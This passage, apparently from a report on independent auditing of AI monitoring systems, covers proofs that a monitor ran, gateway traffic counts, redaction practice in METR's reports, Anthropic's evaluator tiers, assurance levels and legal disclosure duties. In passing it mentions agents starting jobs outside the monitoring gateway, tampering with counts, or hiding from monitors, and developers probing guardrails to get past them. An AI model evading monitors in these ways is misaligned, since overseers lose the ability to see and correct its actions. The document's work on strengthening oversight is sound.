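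Both FlashProve and Sable prove the output of a modified model that calculates only with whole numbers. Ordinary models use rounded decimals, and small rounding differences can change which word comes next. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's top choice at every token. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 86% of the time. A session that the original monitor scored at 0.61 might get 0.59 from the whole-number version and fall below the threshold. The company would have to run the whole-number version, and testers would have to measure that version's detection rate.

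Methods that need less computation check only part of the work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method in which a company commits to every intermediate value in a calculation, a step that took 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals a few of the values for checking. A single check could miss a small falsified part of the calculation, and each check reveals some of the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) instead proves a sample of the model's layers. Its largest test was a single run on a model with 70 billion parameters. CommitLLM, from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, lets a provider serve an openly released model as usual and answer audits later.

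An inspector with access to the weights could use an even simpler method. *TOPLOC* makes compact fingerprints of a model's internal activity, which the inspector compares with a fresh run of the same model. In its tests, the method caught every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, without false alarms.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits, sampling for large streams of data, and trusted hardware where people accept the manufacturer's word. A company could combine these for a monitor by having trusted hardware sign every score and generating full zero-knowledge proofs for a few scores chosen at random.

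### Keeping the auditor's test private

The auditor also needs to keep its test sessions private, because a company that sees them can tune its monitor to them or recognise them next time. Bucknall and colleagues describe a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to hide. With a monitor, the auditor wants to know exactly which version is running, while the company wants to see what the auditor is doing with its system.

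Most proposals protect only the company. Bucknall and colleagues point out that in Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' system, the company sees the whole audit. When evaluators test a model through the company's servers, they have to trust that it isn't recording their questions. The position paper suggests a neutral intermediary, new cryptographic methods or secure hardware as possible solutions. The protocol from Schnabl and colleagues uses secure hardware, and neither side can read what the other sends to the secure environment.

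*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) uses private information retrieval, which lets an auditor fetch entries from a database without its owner learning which ones. A company could score 100,000 sessions, commit to all the scores, and let the auditor retrieve 300 this way. The company couldn't treat those 300 differently because it wouldn't know which they were.

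Secrecy can also make an audit less effective. After METR, then called ARC, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a company can give much of that help by sharing more about its model, even if auditors then spend some time rediscovering what the company already knows.

### What a valid proof leaves open

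A monitor can work badly even when there is valid proof that it ran. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails that Jin and colleagues ran, detected only 54% of unsafe content in their tests, and 41% of its flags were wrong. A signed document would still have correctly shown that it ran. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising such a document as proof of safety, partly because a malicious developer can study the public guardrail and learn to get past it.

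Fingerprints could delay improvements to a monitor if every change had to be inspected first. A company that finds a serious weakness should be able to fix it the same day, publish the new fingerprint, and have inspectors review the change afterwards.

A proof about the monitoring software can't show that people act on its flags. The system could sign the time at which a reviewer opens each case, which would reveal a queue that nobody had touched for a week. But those signed times couldn't show that the reviewer read the case carefully or had the authority to stop the agent. Staged incidents are better evidence of both.

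Proofs of individual scores also do not show whether all the traffic reaches the monitor. A company could present 900,000 valid proofs without mentioning another 100,000 sessions that the monitor never read.

### Counting the traffic

Signed counts can reveal some of those missing sessions. Suppose all requests from a company's agents pass through one gateway server, which numbers each request and hashes its contents. The monitor signs the number and hash of every request it scores. An auditor can then compare the gateway's count with the monitor's every day and ask the company about each request that has no signed score.

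The totals could still hide false entries, so an auditor needs to check a sample. The company first commits to the whole day's log. Then 300 requests are selected using a public source of random numbers that neither side controls. For each one, the company must show the gateway's record and the monitor's signed score. If the company chose the sample itself, or knew which requests would be checked before committing to the log, it could fill in only the entries the auditor would see.

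If all 300 sampled requests have valid scores, probably fewer than 1% of all requests lack one. Comparing the two hashes also shows whether the monitor received the whole request. If software had cut off the end of a long session before scoring it, the hashes would differ.

An agent that starts a job outside the gateway leaves no gap in the numbering. An auditor could look for such jobs by comparing the gateway's total with cloud bills or with the hours the company's chips were busy. This wouldn't catch a small job, but if the chips had done twice as much work as the gateway recorded, the company would have to explain the difference.

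Agents could also interfere with the counting, and monitoring gaps like those OpenAI disclosed in October can open between inspections. Punto Informatico reports that METR and Redwood Research advised OpenAI to check that monitoring takes place and to better separate the monitoring system from the agents. The counting program should therefore run where agents can't change it and send a signed count to an outside party every minute.

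Companies have their own reasons to want this kind of evidence. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that verifying a model's outputs also helps a developer detect tampering by insiders. If a minute's count failed to arrive, both the company and the outside party would know when to start looking, even if they couldn't tell at first whether an agent, an employee or a power cut was responsible.

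## What the public is told: redactions, assurance levels and legal duties

Inspectors may read all of a monitor's code, but nearly everyone who relies on their work sees only the short report they publish. Readers can judge that report only if the inspectors state in it what they set out to check, what they had access to, what they left unchecked, what they concluded, and what they removed before publication.

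### The parts of a public report

Suppose inspectors publish this paragraph about version 3.2 of the invented company's monitor:

> From 24 August to 11 September 2026 we examined version 3.2 of the monitor on the company's central agent server. We read its code, instructions and settings, compared its log with the server's own, and interviewed nine employees. We did not examine agents on employees' machines or the work of the staff who review flags. We conclude that the monitor scored about 94% of the server's sessions in August. We removed the threshold and the names of two tools at the company's request. These details would not change our conclusion.

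The inspectors named the server. Without that detail, a reader might apply the 94% coverage figure to every agent in the company. Their account of the logs shows that they measured coverage themselves rather than copying it from a company document. Because they mention the staff who review flags, readers also know that no outsider has tested the company's promise to open 95% of flagged sessions within four hours.

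A company can also withhold evidence without redacting any text, and an outside reviewer may not check whether the omission was appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But the report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had summarised without publishing, such as an internal survey of how employees use its models. METR had seen some of this evidence during other work, but told readers that it hadn't reviewed whether leaving the evidence out was appropriate.

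Brundage and colleagues would add the auditor's level of assurance, reasoning and recommendations to such a report. The auditor should also explain why anything was excluded from the audit, such as the company denying access. The company's board and senior executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. Other employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

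A fair summary has to report each finding correctly and reflect the balance of the findings. Readers couldn't judge from the redacted summary of the OpenAI pilot whether it was fair in this sense.

### How METR words its redaction statements

METR's Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI opens by stating that, except where noted, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions" from any participating company.

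The word "important" allows for other redactions. METR acknowledges that the companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it made a subjective judgement about which removals to mention. The words "our conclusions" also limit the statement to what METR was assessing, which was whether agents inside the companies could start running without human knowledge or permission, and how hard they would be to stop. The companies may have withheld information relevant to other questions, such as how often one company's monitor misses a stolen password.

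The statement covers only companies that stayed to the end. METR let each participant leave silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information. If a company had withdrawn because its results looked bad, readers might not have learned that it had taken part.

METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could release. METR then wrote the public report, which did not itself need the companies' approval. It sent them a draft a week before publication and, in response to their feedback, made minor edits to correct errors or add information.

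METR also says that it needs good relations with the companies, so it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but the report wasn't written to identify the company with the weakest monitoring.

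In November 2026 METR published two more reports, both about Anthropic, with different redaction statements:

| METR's report | What the company could remove | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Non-public information about itself | Nothing else important was missing, except where noted |
| Review of part of Anthropic's August risk report | Any non-public information | The review describes every important redaction |
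| Assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) makes a weaker promise than the spring report, though in similar words. Important evidence can be missing as long as the review describes the gap, so that readers can see where they are relying on METR's judgement.

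Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR analysed Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and concluded that the company was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. Redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

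METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions a bigger problem for readers. Another expert might reach a different conclusion from the same evidence, and outsiders can't find out whether one would. This matters less for something like a count of log entries, where a second competent inspector would probably get the same number.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He accepted that removing so much made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. This defence is weaker for monitoring methods, because the public benefits when rivals copy them.

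An auditor can also judge whether a company's redactions were justified. For its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, METR read the unredacted version and assessed the redaction decisions against four criteria, including their scope. Readers learn more from this than from an assurance that the redactions don't affect the report's conclusions, since a company could remove too much without affecting them.

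### Anthropic's three tiers of evaluator

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced three tiers of outside evaluator, which Reuters describes by their access and their right to publish:

| | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Enough for a narrowly scoped investigation | More information | Close to an employee's |
| Needs Anthropic's approval to publish? | Yes | No | No |
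| Redactions | Anthropic can refuse approval | Anthropic can require them, and the evaluator can criticise them publicly | Similar to the second tier |
| Named evaluator | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | None | METR |

METR was the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but can require it to redact information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, without revealing what they covered.

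METR's staff normally can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, so they can't judge whether withholding those facts from the public matters. Without customer data, for instance, they can't check a misuse monitor on real customers' sessions.

A model's architecture could also affect how well a monitor works. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, a monitor that reads the written reasoning would have less to check. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes really justify it. This depends on someone at Anthropic recognising that a design change matters to the evaluators.

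Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners permanently inside the largest banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't send them away.

The first tier gives evaluators less freedom. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards. A new evaluator therefore has to satisfy the company it is evaluating before it can publish without that company's approval. Anthropic may reasonably want to see whether a new partner can keep secrets before granting more access, but the arrangement gives the evaluator a reason to soften its criticism in the first report.

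METR's November assessment doesn't show how the third tier works in practice. McCandlish wrote that the work behind it began well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The narrower categories will first be seriously tested when METR wants to publish something damaging from inside the company. NDTV reports that METR has said it will openly describe the scope, access and other limitations of that work.

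### Who controls what evaluators publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have editorial independence. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two people said Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October.

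The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, to keep secrets from reaching rivals. An evaluator could accept the bar on working at two companies without giving up any control of its report. Having colleagues watch could make staff less willing to talk, so METR has asked developers to allow private interviews.

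Anthropic replied that Reuters' account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

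Neither reply fully contradicts the report. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and it later made this official in its tiers. OpenAI did not say in its reply how much it treats as confidential. If a company can treat everything it hasn't published as confidential, it could use its right to redact confidential information to remove nearly all the evidence from a report while leaving the conclusions intact. One contract that Reuters saw barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

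Companies can also influence a report without removing anything. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They also acknowledged that they made drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. A redaction statement wouldn't normally cover wording the evaluators softened themselves.

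Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access, even if nobody says so. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter setting minimum conditions, including independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House accord that six companies signed in September lists independent evaluation among its four measures, but doesn't specify how to carry it out.

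*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how to disclose the results of outside assessments. It collects proposals that would make evaluators less dependent on the companies, including pooled funding, a legal right to publish critical findings, and having a regulator assign a different auditor from a list each time. A company then couldn't respond to a critical report by choosing a more favorable auditor the following year.

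### Four levels of assurance

Two reports can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how confident an auditor is, and which errors the audit could have missed:

| Level | Typical length | Access | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment |
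| 2, moderate | Months or longer | Partial view of the systems' internals, extensive documents, interviews | Problems in parts the auditor didn't sample, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Full view of the models, authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditor's own monitoring tools |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

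At the first level, the auditor mostly accepts the company's statements without checking them. At the second, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathered directly and checks that the systems it examined are the ones in use. The third level assumes that the auditor's monitoring tools work and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. The fourth is meant to satisfy people who expect the company to cheat, such as the parties to an international treaty.

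Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the first assurance level and $1 million or more at the second. The higher levels might cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they recommended the first level as a minimum for all advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered the third very difficult at the time and the fourth infeasible.

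An assurance level describes how strong the evidence about a monitor is, so an auditor could be highly confident that a monitor is bad. Some inspections don't fit neatly into one level. The OpenAI pilot had the deep access of the second level but the short duration and narrow subject of the first. A report on such an inspection should explain this mix, because a reader who saw only "level 2" might assume months of work.

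Because systems change, Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when they no longer hold. For a monitor, one condition could be that its published fingerprint stays the same.

A company might try to protect a good result by refusing to show the auditor its worst system. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors treat a refusal without adequate justification as evidence against the company, which reduces what it gains by hiding something. They also propose a fair process for settling disputes about refusals.

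Suppose an auditor wants to measure what share of a million requests a monitor scored. The company shows the logs for 800,000 of them, and the monitor scored 95% of those, or 760,000. The company refuses without good reason to show the logs for the other 200,000. If the auditor ignored those requests, they would report 95% coverage. The true figure could be anywhere from 76%, if the monitor scored none of the withheld requests, to 96%, if it scored them all. The fairest approach would be to report that range, state that the company refused access, and use 76% for any decision that depends on the monitor.

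The rule is stricter than ordinary financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues cite two auditing standards in support of it, the international ISA 705 and the American AS 3105. Under both, an auditor who can't get enough evidence issues a qualified opinion or declines to give an opinion, and issues an adverse opinion only with evidence that the accounts are materially wrong. A company that refuses access may be hiding a weak monitor, but it may also be obeying a privacy law or protecting a customer, so the auditor needs to ask for its reasons before drawing a conclusion.

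*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses four ratings. The lowest, 1, means that the assessors had inadequate access to perform the evaluation, and it doesn't depend on why a company refused access. If they lack the access to rate even one part of a stage, both that stage and the system overall get a 1. A company whose monitor had excellent logging and scoring would still get a 1 overall if it refused to show how people handle alerts. Each stage also has its own rating in the report, so readers can see where the problem lies.

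### Older pairs of public text and private check

Other industries have long published a short text about a product or service while independent specialists examined the private details:

| Scheme | What the specialists examine | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 and SOC 3 | A service company's controls over customers' data, such as rules for who can log in | The SOC 3 report: the auditor's opinion, the company's own claim and a short description of the system |
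| Common Criteria | A product's design and security functions | A trimmed security target and a certification report |
| FIPS 140-3 | The design, code and behaviour of an encryption module | A non-proprietary security policy and a certificate |

Accountants write SOC reports under standards set by the American Institute of CPAs. The more thorough type of SOC 2 report lists each control the auditor tested over a period of months, how the auditor tested it and what went wrong. Companies usually share it in confidence, and only with customers and other readers who understand the system. A SOC 3 report covers the same kind of examination but leaves out the tests and their results, so the company can publish it on its website.

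A monitor could likewise have two reports, a detailed one for readers such as a bank about to let an AI company's agents into its network, and a short one for the public. But a short public report like SOC 3 is of little use for comparing companies, because two companies can both get a clean opinion even if the auditor found many more exceptions at one of them. A short report on a monitor should therefore include at least the coverage, detection and false-alarm rates.

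Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems. The manufacturer writes a security target, which defines the product, the threats it should resist and the functions that resist them. A licensed laboratory tests the product against this document, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work. The manufacturer may publish a version of the target without its proprietary technical details. This version must still represent the full one truthfully and include what a reader needs to understand the product's security properties and the scope of the evaluation.

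This rule sets a minimum that a company can't redact, whereas METR's statements give its judgment of redactions the company has already made. For a monitor, the rule would let a company redact the threshold and the scoring instructions, but not the list of harms, the activity covered or the version tested.

One weakness of Common Criteria is that the manufacturer writes the security target, so it can choose easy threats. A product may earn a valid certificate for resisting careless users even though a determined attacker could break it. A scheme for monitors could easily have the same weakness, allowing an AI company to obtain a certificate for a monitor that catches agents only when they don't try to hide.

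FIPS 140-3 avoids part of this problem because the standard itself sets the requirements. It applies to modules that encrypt data for the US and Canadian governments. An accredited laboratory tests each module, and a joint programme of the two governments reviews the results before issuing a certificate. The public security policy describes the module's functions, the roles of its users, its self-tests and how to run it in its approved mode. Buyers can check that they are using the product as tested without seeing the source code.

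Each FIPS certificate covers specific versions of an encryption module. If the manufacturer fixes a flaw, the new version may need another review before it counts as validated, so a buyer may have to choose between a certified version and a safer one. Buyers would face this choice more often under a similar scheme for monitors, because companies change their monitors far more often than manufacturers change encryption hardware. The scheme would also lack detailed requirements like those of FIPS, because nobody has agreed on how a good monitor must perform.

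### What the law requires companies to describe

California and the EU both expect AI companies to publish something about their safety measures and allow them to withhold some details. An EU court has also ruled on what companies must explain to a person affected by an automated decision:

| | What the company must explain | What it may withhold | Who can see more |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | How it manages catastrophic risk, including from internal use of its models | Details that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The state's emergency office, which receives summaries of internal risk assessments |
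| EU code of practice | A summary of its safety framework and model reports, where this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks | Details that would weaken its safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | The EU's AI Office, which receives the full documents |
| EU court ruling C-203/22 | How it used a person's data to reach an automated decision | Whatever an authority or court decides it may keep secret | The authority or court |

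California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Such a company must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. These explicitly include the risk that a model gets around oversight mechanisms, so a company that relies on a monitor to manage that risk has good reason to describe it. But the law doesn't require a company to have a monitor, or to publish the monitor's coverage or detection rate.

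If the company redacts a published document, it must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. No official automatically receives the full framework, but the company must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state exempts these summaries from public-records requests.

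The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that claimed to monitor every internal agent while knowing that a fifth of them were unmonitored could be penalized. A claim that it monitors its agents "extensively" would be much harder to prove false, so the law may unintentionally encourage companies to make vague claims.

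New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended act closely follows California's law, but it requires companies to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. In their January review, Brundage and colleagues judged that both states' laws only partially covered harm from unintended AI behaviour, while the EU code covered it fully.

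The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter give the AI Office their framework without redactions. They also give it a report on each model, from which they may remove only what national security law requires. The public gets summaries at most. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that the code also requires independent outside assessors under certain conditions. A company does not need them if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it has looked for qualified assessors and found none.

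The EU's AI Office can therefore compare the full text with the public one, a check that California's law doesn't provide. This helps the public only if the office has enough specialists to read the documents critically and acts on what it finds.

Whitford (2026), in *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable*, reported in August that both state and federal politicians in the US were also proposing outside auditors. Goyal and colleagues cite a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, which a member of the House of Representatives introduced on 23 July 2026. Its full title mentions independent evaluation and reporting, but the bill imposes no duties unless it becomes law.

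The EU court ruling concerns explanations to individuals rather than general descriptions. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check had found her a poor credit risk. She asked the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, how it had reached this result, and the agency limited its answer, citing trade secrecy.

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU decided that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Handing over a complex formula wouldn't be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The agency might instead explain how different data about her would have changed the result.

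The ruling could matter for monitors that judge customers, for example if one automatically closed someone's account and the consequences were serious enough for the same data protection rule to apply. An explanation of what would have changed the result could help an innocent customer correct a mistake, but it could also help an attacker avoid being flagged next time.

The court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Under Anthropic's tiers, by contrast, METR can publicly criticise a redaction, but it can't ask anyone independent to overturn it. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration for such disputes, in which a third party would read the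 redacted passage and decide whether the public should see it.
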